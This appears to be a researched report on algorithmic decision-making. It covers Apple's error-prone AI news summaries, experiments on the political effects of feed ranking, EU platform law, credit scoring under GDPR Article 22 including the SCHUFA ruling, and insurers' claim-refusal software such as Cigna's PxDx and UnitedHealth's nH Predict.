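Apple's iPhone software went further than ranking news and rewrote it, using a language model to condense several notifications into a line or two. In December 2024, a summary of BBC alerts contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Another summary, of New York Times alerts, included a false report that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. In January 2025, a third described Luke Littler as the world darts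 champion before he had played the final.

The BBC complained, and in mid-January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they might contain errors.

A BBC editor had approved the original alerts, but no one at the BBC or Apple approved the sentence that reached the phone. Apple's software therefore decided the final wording, which appeared under the BBC's name. Readers could tap through to the real story, but people use alerts to decide whether they need to do that. Ranking an accurate story too low in a feed doesn't change what the story says, whereas this alert could leave readers believing something that no journalist had written.

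### Switching the algorithm off

It is easy to spot an inaccurate alert but hard to tell how a ranking affects someone's opinions. Researchers can measure that effect only by giving similar people different feeds, much as the bail researchers withheld a risk score at random.

The largest test took place around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a random group on each platform got a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual algorithmic one.

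People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms than those with the algorithmic feed, about a fifth less on Facebook. They also saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil language on Facebook. But the researchers found no significant effect on people's polarisation, political knowledge or other main political attitudes.

Meta changed its algorithm during the study, however. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of them meant to limit false claims about the vote. They estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24% while the measures were in force. The group that kept the algorithmic feed was therefore seeing less misinformation than Facebook users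 normally did.

This criticism most weakens the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed would. In an ordinary month, the difference might have been smaller or reversed. The effect of the emergency measures on the findings about attitudes is less clear. A stronger contrast between the feeds might have changed attitudes, but nobody ran that experiment. Guess and colleagues had cautioned that their results might not apply at other times.

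### Switching the algorithm on

People who had used Facebook for years before the study had already seen a lot of algorithmic content, so Gauthier and colleagues wondered whether switching the algorithm off came too late to undo its influence. In the summer of 2023, they ran an experiment on X, without the company's cooperation, that tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand, so those assigned to the algorithmic feed were switching to it. The other 3,759 had started with the algorithmic feed, and roughly half of them switched to the chronological one.

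The table gives the difference that switching made, compared with people who had the same feed at the start and kept it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Thought investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
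| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the "switched on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "switched off" column are. The "switched off" group was more than three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each side.

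Gauthier and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, algorithmic and chronological. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists more often. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one.

People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers later checked what these users would see in a chronological feed and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched it on. People who turn the algorithm off therefore still see posts from accounts they found through it.

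Participants in the experiment had chosen their original feed themselves, a weakness that randomisation couldn't remove. People who actively choose a chronological feed may react differently to what an algorithm shows them. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known differences, but they acknowledge that traits such as a desire for control could explain part of the contrast. The political effects appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, and the experiment tested X's 2023 algorithm, which the company has since replaced.

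### Moving hostile posts up or down

Both of these experiments changed the whole feed, but Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reranked only one kind of post. Their browser extension used a language model to recognise posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, then moved them up or down in the user's ordinary X feed.

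For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues varied how many hostile posts appeared in the feeds of 1,256 participants. People who saw fewer came to feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other side. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

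Two points is a small change, and a ten-day study can't show whether it would last. But the researchers made feelings towards the other party slightly warmer without removing anyone's posts, and they didn't need X's permission. X could adjust everyone's feed in the same way, to make those feelings warmer or colder.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments are easier to reconcile in light of what each one changed. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues got the same null result when they did this on X, and found an effect only when they introduced the algorithm to people who had been avoiding it.

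The outcomes also differ. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side are long-standing attitudes that may not change in a few weeks, while fewer people have fixed views about a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader. Piccardi and colleagues did change how much people disliked the other party, but they targeted the posts most likely to provoke that dislike. Replacing an entire feed changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment and news, and some of the effects may cancel out.

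The platforms may also matter. Facebook was under emergency measures in late 2020, while X in 2023 had a new owner and unusually political users. The experiments can't show how much of the difference these conditions explain, because no one has yet run the same test on both platforms at once.

### Do feeds steer opinion or reflect it?

Platforms can argue that their feeds mostly give people what they have asked for, and the X data offer some support for this. Conservative posts made up 54.2% of the political posts that the algorithm showed to Republicans and Independents, and 9.3% of those it showed to Democrats. Most of that gap of about 45 points was already there in the chronological feeds. The algorithm raised the conservative share by only 1.8 points for Republicans and Independents and 3.9 points for Democrats. On these figures, whom people follow affects the politics of their feed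 far more than how X ranks it.

But people choose whom to follow partly from what the feed has shown them. People who used the algorithmic feed in 2023 chose to follow the conservative activists, but fewer would have done so without it. Following an account is therefore poor evidence that the feed only reflects a user's tastes, just as a judge's agreement with a bail score is poor evidence that the score persuaded her.

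The evidence suggests that a feed can shift some views by a few percentage points, mostly on subjects where people haven't made up their minds, and that the shift can last after the feed is switched off. This effect is easy to exaggerate. Seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change party support, and most of the people who switched it on gave the same answers they would have given anyway. The effect is too small to detect in any single reader, but a platform with tens of millions of users can still shift many people's views.

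### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than those run by small firms, to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommendation systems use to decide what a user sees, and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users switch between them easily.

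Article 38 also requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommendation system, at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. Showing posts in chronological order is one way to comply.

Plain-language disclosure can be too imprecise to show how a feed ranks posts. X could truthfully say that replies count for more than likes whether a reply's weight was 5 or 13.5, and readers still wouldn't know which of the two invented posts came first. Outside experts may learn more, because regulators can require very large platforms to explain how their systems work, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request unpublished data to study risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer think these requests could extend to source code, though the law doesn't mention it.

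The alternative feed can also change without users noticing. X's "Following" tab was the chronological option in the 2023 experiment. By November 2025 X was ranking that feed by algorithm too, according to a news report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026). If the ranking relies on a user's past behaviour, X would have to comply with Article 38 by offering another feed that isn't based on profiling.

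The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act was €120 million, against X in December 2025, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for the ranking of posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to the use of Grok in the recommendation system. The following month it told TikTok that, in its preliminary view, the app's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the law. AliExpress, an online marketplace, had made binding commitments in 2025 that covered the transparency of its recommendations.

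In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep the feed they had chosen. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued because Facebook and Instagram offered users a feed not based on profiling but switched them back to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. Meta said it would appeal.

Under the ruling, a choice that users must repeat every day hardly counts as a choice, which fits what is known about defaults. The X experiment suggests that a lasting option would most benefit people who choose it early. People who switch off the algorithmic feed after years of use will still be following the accounts it led them to.

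## Credit: scores that lenders rely on

In lending, one company often calculates a score and another uses it to approve or refuse a loan. Credit bureaus gather records of people's debts and payments from many lenders and sell reports and scores based on them. American bureaus use formulas from the company FICO, and SCHUFA, a private company, does similar work in Germany. French and Belgian banks don't share customer data in this way, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

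If a bank refuses everyone below a certain score, the credit bureau can tell people who complain that it only supplied information, and the bank can tell them it doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether the bureau's scoring counts as a decision.

### How a bureau builds a score

A bureau starts with past borrowers and sorts their loans into those that went well and those that went badly, defined, for example, as falling 90 days behind on a payment. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome from facts known beforehand, such as earlier missed payments, much as the PSA's designers did with court records. FICO keeps its exact formula secret but says payment history makes up about 35% of its score and the amount owed about 30%. The rest depends on the length of credit history, recent applications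 and the mix of loans.

Many scoring systems convert the estimated risk into points. On an invented scale, 500 points means that ten people repay for every one who defaults, and each extra 40 points doubles that ratio:

repayers per defaulter = 10 × 2^((score − 500) ÷ 40)

| Score | Repayers per defaulter | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | 5 | 16.7% |
| 500 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 540 | 20 | 4.8% |
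| 580 | 40 | 2.4% |

The percentages describe groups. Among eleven people with 500 points, the bureau expects one to default, but it can't tell which one.

### How a lender sets its threshold

Suppose a bank gains €300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €4,000 on one that she doesn't. If her chance of default is p, the bank's average result is:

(1 − p) × €300 − p × €4,000

This is positive only if p is below 300 ÷ 4,300, or about 7%. On the invented scale, the bank should therefore lend at 517 points and refuse at 516.

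An applicant with 490 points has a 10.6% chance of default, so lending to people with her score would lose the bank an average of €157 per loan. The bank refuses her, although almost nine in ten of them would repay.

A second bank charges more interest and gains €600 on each repaid loan, with the same loss on a default. It can accept a risk of up to 600 ÷ 4,600, or 13%, which puts its threshold at 477 points. It approves the same applicant and expects to make €111. (This assumes that the higher interest doesn't itself push more borrowers into default.)

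The two banks received the same score and reached opposite decisions. The bureau had chosen which facts to use, how much weight to give each one and what to call a default. Each bank then judged what it could gain or lose, set its own threshold, and decided whether anyone would review applicants who scored below it.

But the bank's threshold is only as accurate as the bureau's estimates. If a recession halves the number of repayers per defaulter at every score, the real risk at 517 points rises to 13%, and the first bank loses nearly €260 on an average loan at its threshold. The bank will learn this from its own borrowers, but it won't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem again, although a bureau can follow some of them if they borrow elsewhere.

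Mistakes in the records also pass from one company to the other. Suppose the applicant has 490 points because she lost 35 for someone else's missed payment. Without that mistake she would have 525, and both banks would accept her. The first bank's staff see only a score that is too low to accept.

### The refused loan in the SCHUFA case

The woman whose case reached the CJEU, known in court papers as OQ, also believed that some of her data was wrong. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some of it.

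SCHUFA gave her a score, which Verfassungsblog reports as 85.96%, and described its methods in broad terms. It would not tell her which facts it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its business customers, and that they made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

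### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

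A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision falls outside Article 22 only if a reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. The article therefore doesn't cover a bank whose staff really weigh each application, even if they look at a score.

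On SCHUFA's account, the score fell outside it too, as mere preparation for somebody else's decision.

### Why the court counted the score as a decision

The CJEU considered each condition in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay, and it found that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling. On the remaining condition, a significant effect on the person, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

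The CJEU ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The court also wanted to close a gap that would have let two companies avoid the duty to explain by dividing the work between them. People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not have given it to her because it had never seen the formula.

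The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling requires the bureau, and not just the lender, to comply with Article 22.

The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law, because one of the exceptions might apply. The obvious candidate was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which sets conditions for using credit scores. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the section regulates how companies use a score and not how a bureau creates one. The CJEU left that court to decide whether the exception applied.

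### Problems with "draws strongly"

Whether a credit score legally counts as a decision now depends on how the lender uses it. In Verfassungsblog, Nathan Genicot objects that the same score could be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not when another treats it as one factor among several. The credit bureau has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not know how a lender will use the score. It could contractually bar lenders from relying on the score alone, but it would struggle to check whether they complied.

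The court also set no figure for how strong the reliance must be. Its finding that low scores were followed by refusals "in almost all cases" is close to an agreement rate, so it doesn't measure the score's influence. A bank that refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores might have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income, while a bank that refuses only 60 might have accepted all 60 without the score. A test based on how often low scores are followed by refusal would cover the first bank more easily, although the score changed far more decisions at the second.

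This objection is weaker where a bank refuses, without further review, anyone who scores below a fixed threshold, because the score then plainly causes the refusal, at least for people who meet the bank's other criteria.

If the credit bureau made the decision, the person who reviews it under the right to human intervention may work for the bureau. That reviewer can remove someone else's missed payment from an applicant's record, but can't change the bank's threshold or grant the loan.

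Genicot nevertheless welcomes the ruling, and suggests treating all credit bureau scores as decisions. He points to the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to disclose a person's score and the main factors that lowered it, for a reasonable fee, regardless of how a lender later uses the score. That rule is easier to apply because nobody first has to measure how much a bank relies on the score. If the EU adopted it in the form he suggests, it would also impose the full duties of Article 22 on scores that hardly affect anyone.

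### What counts as an explanation

The SCHUFA ruling established that a bureau might have to explain its score, but did not settle how much it had to reveal. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's answer, given on 27 February 2025 in an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak.

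The company later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that, to check the company's account, she needed the formula, the value given to each fact about her, and a year's worth of scores calculated the same way.

The CJEU held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula doesn't meet that duty. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result may be enough.

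The bureau could tell the applicant with 490 points that she would have scored 525 without the missed payment. This is more useful to her than a page of equations, because she knows whether she missed the payment. But to tell whether correcting the record would get her the loan, she also needs to know that the bank's threshold is 517, and the bureau may not know that.

A short explanation also has to be true, and the applicant usually can't check whether it is. The court dealt with this by limiting companies' ability to withhold information as secret. A company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

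A bureau can avoid much of this difficulty by using a formula that people can follow. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score that consumers would be able to calculate themselves, based on twelve criteria and ranging from 100 to 999 points.

### Changes to the law since the ruling

In February 2024 the German government proposed replacing section 31 with new rules on scoring. These would have prohibited scores based on people's names, addresses, social media data or payments into and out of their bank accounts. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early, in 2025.

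Article 22 remains in force in its original form, but the EU is considering a rewording that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states have resisted that change. An April 2026 explanatory note on a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), said that the text kept the prohibition. The preamble would clarify that, under the contract exception, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. On a strict reading of the current law, a bank with enough staff to read its applications might not be able to claim that automation is necessary. The clarification would remove that objection.

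The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. None of this is law yet, as the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, a separate EU law that member states must apply from 20 November 2026, will matter more to many borrowers. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing, she will be able to ask the lender for an explanation and give her view. The lender, which has the power to grant the loan, will also have to review its decision if she asks. These rights will apply even if the processing isn't the sole basis for the decision, so she won't have to show how strongly the lender relied on a score.

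The United Kingdom has moved further from the original Article 22, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced with rules that took effect in February 2026. A lender may now make solely automated decisions using ordinary financial data without relying on one of the three exceptions. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a standard that Europeans have had to take from guidelines.

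American law regulates the refusal notice far more than who or what made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, failing to reach a qualifying score isn't a sufficient reason. If the lender used a credit bureau's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the main factors behind it. The first bank would therefore have to mention the missed payment, not just the 490 points.

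A score threshold that applies equally to everybody can still exclude one racial group more often than another, and American fair-lending rules have traditionally allowed claims based on such effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give these claims less priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing them from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither step changed lenders' duty to give reasons for a refusal, but those reasons don't show an applicant how the threshold affects other people.

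### Letting lenders adjust the machine's assessment

Under European law, a person who can depart from a score is meant to protect borrowers from its mistakes. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether letting people depart from a score also helps lenders. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores businesses for suppliers that deliver goods before they are paid. Its model used a neural network, a form of machine learning, to predict whether a customer would pay on time. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit.

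The experiment covered 428 lenders with almost 500,000 customers between them. On 30 November 2018 a random half of the lenders got a slider on their screens, set to the recommended limit. They could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about a customer. The others saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation, but many had internal controls that required them either to follow it strictly or to get a senior manager's approval to override it. Most used Credit2B's report as paperwork for approving a loan, and moving the slider changed the report. The slider therefore made an override much easier to justify within the firm, whereas RealPage's software had allegedly made overrides harder.

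After the slider was introduced, the gap between recommended and actual lending grew by 18% more among lenders who had it than among those who didn't. Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving credit from the safest customers to some with lower scores without lending more in total.

Defaults then fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider. A "default" here could be a payment only a few days late, but these lenders also had fewer debts go to collection agencies. The gains came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For private companies with accounts, the lenders with the slider did no better than the others.

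They did worse with customers whom several suppliers were competing for. Payment problems increased in that group, although the lenders' total orders grew by 68% more than those of the control group. Costello and colleagues suggest that some lenders knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The model predicted late payment, but the lenders' goal was to make money, so if Costello and colleagues are right, comparing defaults alone would count a commercial choice as an error.

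The results cover only two months after the change, and Credit2B didn't record where lenders set the slider, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They also hadn't registered a plan in advance for comparing different kinds of customer. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The random assignment is still good evidence that easier overrides improved payment overall in this setting, but both groups had the model's advice, so the results don't show that people would beat the model on their own.

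Suppliers also talk to their customers and see their orders, while a bank assessing a stranger's online application may know little beyond the form and the score. Another randomised experiment, *Rise of the Machines*, compared human and automated decisions on car loans and found that the automated process produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the automated process on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complicated ones. The gap was larger around thresholds where staff's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

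The two experiments are compatible if discretion helps only people who know something the model doesn't and have no strong reason to misuse it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern at a company lending to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit to the model's recommendations when they used information that is hard to put into figures, and less when their own interests interfered.

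How lenders tell staff to use an algorithm's recommendations may also matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

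## Health insurance: algorithms in decisions to refuse claims

Health insurers, like lenders, employ people who can overrule software's recommendations. But an insurer's refusal affects someone who has already paid for cover and may be too ill to contest it. American insurers generally say that only a doctor can refuse a claim on medical grounds, so their software is officially advisory. Two systems, Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, have raised doubts about how much of the decision the doctor really makes.

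### From claim to appeal

After treating a patient, a doctor or hospital sends the insurer a claim with codes for the diagnosis and each test or procedure. Software checks whether the patient was insured on that date, whether anyone has already billed for the same treatment, and whether the codes are valid. It can pay a straightforward claim without anyone reading it.

For other claims, the insurer has to decide whether the patient needed the treatment, because policies cover only "medically necessary" care. Typically, a nurse screens these claims and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides them. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records.

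Insurers can also decide whether to cover care before or during treatment. Under prior authorisation, a doctor needs the insurer's approval before treating the patient. In a continued-stay review, the insurer decides whether to keep paying for a patient already in a nursing home. A refusal after treatment leaves the patient with a bill, but a refusal beforehand may mean she never gets the treatment, and a refusal during a stay may mean she goes home too soon.

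A patient can appeal a refusal, first to the insurer and then usually to an independent reviewer. Members of Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, have five levels of appeal, the last in federal court.

### Cigna's PxDx

Processing a medical refusal can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, as much as many routine tests, so Cigna used to pay for some tests without checking whether patients needed them. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna then found a cheaper way to refuse these claims. A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept each test or procedure. Cigna called the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

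If the diagnosis on a claim isn't on the list for that procedure, the software marks the claim for refusal. Medical directors then sign the refusals electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

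300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours.

At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. A doctor who hasn't opened the file has no basis for disagreeing with the software. Her signature therefore gives her formal authority but almost no effective authority, and it puts her name on the letter the patient receives.

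Cigna's planning documents give unusually direct evidence of the system's influence. In 2014 the company was paying for a test of the autonomic nervous system whatever the patient's diagnosis. It added the test to the list after a presentation estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. All of these refusals would be due to the list, because Cigna would otherwise have paid the claims.

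These refusals may have been justified. Muney said the list picked out care that was unnecessary or even harmful, which Cigna had a right to refuse. But a mismatch between two codes can also come from a typing error or an unusual patient, and the codes don't show what caused it.

Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected that he lacked vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

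Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and called the claim that its doctors could reject claims without examining them "incorrect". It also said nobody goes without care, because the reviews come after treatment. The reviews can't prevent treatment already given, but someone who has had to pay $350 may hesitate before having the next test. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approves, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from the 300,000 refusals.

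Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that it had failed to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, The Hospitalist reported. In 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. A ruling at that stage decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true.

### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount for each member, so an insurer that spends less on care can keep more of the money. Nursing home stays after a hospital admission are among the larger costs. In 2020 UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a company that manages such stays for several insurers. It renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in the trade publication Becker's.

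Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, described how naviHealth's software, nH Predict, works. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of six million patients and uses the length of their stays to forecast how long this patient will need to stay. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it forecast 17 days.

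An average length of stay can fit a group of patients well and still be wrong for almost everyone in it. If half of a group of similar patients need 12 days and half need 22, the average is 17, and an insurer that stops paying on day 17 cuts five days from everyone in the slower half. The length of past stays also depends on more than medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a researcher on algorithmic bias, pointed out that some earlier patients left because they couldn't afford to stay, and the software learns from their stays too.

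Frances Walter, aged 85, went into a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, used naviHealth software, which forecast that she would need 16.6 days of care. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment.

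KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and their advocates in several states noticed the same coincidence between the forecast and the date payment stopped. This doesn't prove that doctors copied the forecast. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a case, and if reviews take place around the forecast date, refusals will cluster there even when every doctor decides independently. The software would then be mediating, because it influences when the doctor considers ending payment.

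### Targets tied to the forecast

Ross and Herman obtained documents showing that naviHealth also set staff targets based on the forecast. In 2022 it expected coordinators to keep stays within 3% of the forecast length, and in 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%.

The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. Ten patients with a forecast of 17 days each have 170 days between them, so a 1% margin allows fewer than two extra days in total. If two of them need five extra days each, the coordinator can meet the target only if the other eight patients' combined stays are more than eight days shorter than forecast.

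Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said naviHealth fired her for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including this one. Other former staff said managers questioned people who repeatedly asked for longer stays. The company replied that the target was one of several measures, that it didn't apply to any individual patient's care, and that missing it led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons.

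Coordinators can approve more days, but only a doctor can refuse them and stop payment. In principle this favours the patient, but coordinators also decide whether to press for an extension, and the target gives them a reason not to. In 2021 staff complained that a doctor kept cutting off patients they had marked as not ready to leave. A supervisor answered that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If that was accurate, neither the coordinators nor the doctor gave patients much protection.

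### The case against UnitedHealth

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and other members have since joined them. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealth denies this, and its lawyers say in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only the company's medical directors refuse care, after individual review and without relying on nH Predict's forecast. The company then employed about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. Coordinators had not used nH Predict for prior authorisation since May 2023.

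In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims for breach of contract, since UnitedHealth had written in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The families therefore have to show that the software made those decisions instead, but not that it was inaccurate.

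In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The families can also see information about coordinators' performance and pay incentives, but not the source code. The order left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

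That was still unresolved in the summer. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 14 September as the deadline for the families' expert evidence on whether the case can cover all affected members.

### What the Senate investigators found

In October 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published refusal rates for the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) drew on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. It gives these rates for UnitedHealthcare's answers to prior authorisation requests:

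| Type of care | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in facilities after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing homes | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The overall refusal rate hardly changed, so the published figures did not show the rise in refusals of nursing home care. In 2022, CVS also refused care after a hospital stay about three times as often as care in general, and Humana refused it more than 16 times as often.

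The table is weaker evidence about nH Predict. It counts requests to enter a facility, while the main complaint about the software concerns stays that ended too soon. It is also unclear when naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare. The Senate staff treat 2022 as the first full year, but UnitedHealth says the work began in July 2019, which would mean that most of the rise came well after naviHealth arrived. The staff call the figures troubling whether software or human discretion produced them.

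The documents show more about what the companies wanted from automation. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model for approving requests automatically, reviews got faster and refusals increased. According to the minutes of a meeting, refusals increased because of evidence that earlier reviewers had missed, which may be right. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought it should refuse. Both companies say their software can't issue a final refusal, but whoever sets the threshold for automatic approval also decides how many patients' requests go to a reviewer.

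### Why reversals on appeal don't give the error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused about 3.4 million prior authorisation requests in 2022. Patients appealed against fewer than 10% of those refusals, and insurers reversed the vast majority of the ones they reconsidered. Critics often conclude that most refusals are wrong.

The original complaint against UnitedHealth made a strong version of this argument. It alleged that only about 0.2% of members appeal, that more than 90% of those who do win, and that nH Predict therefore has an error rate of 90%. On those figures, out of 10,000 refusals:

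- 20 people appeal
- 18 of them win
- 9,980 never have their refusal checked.

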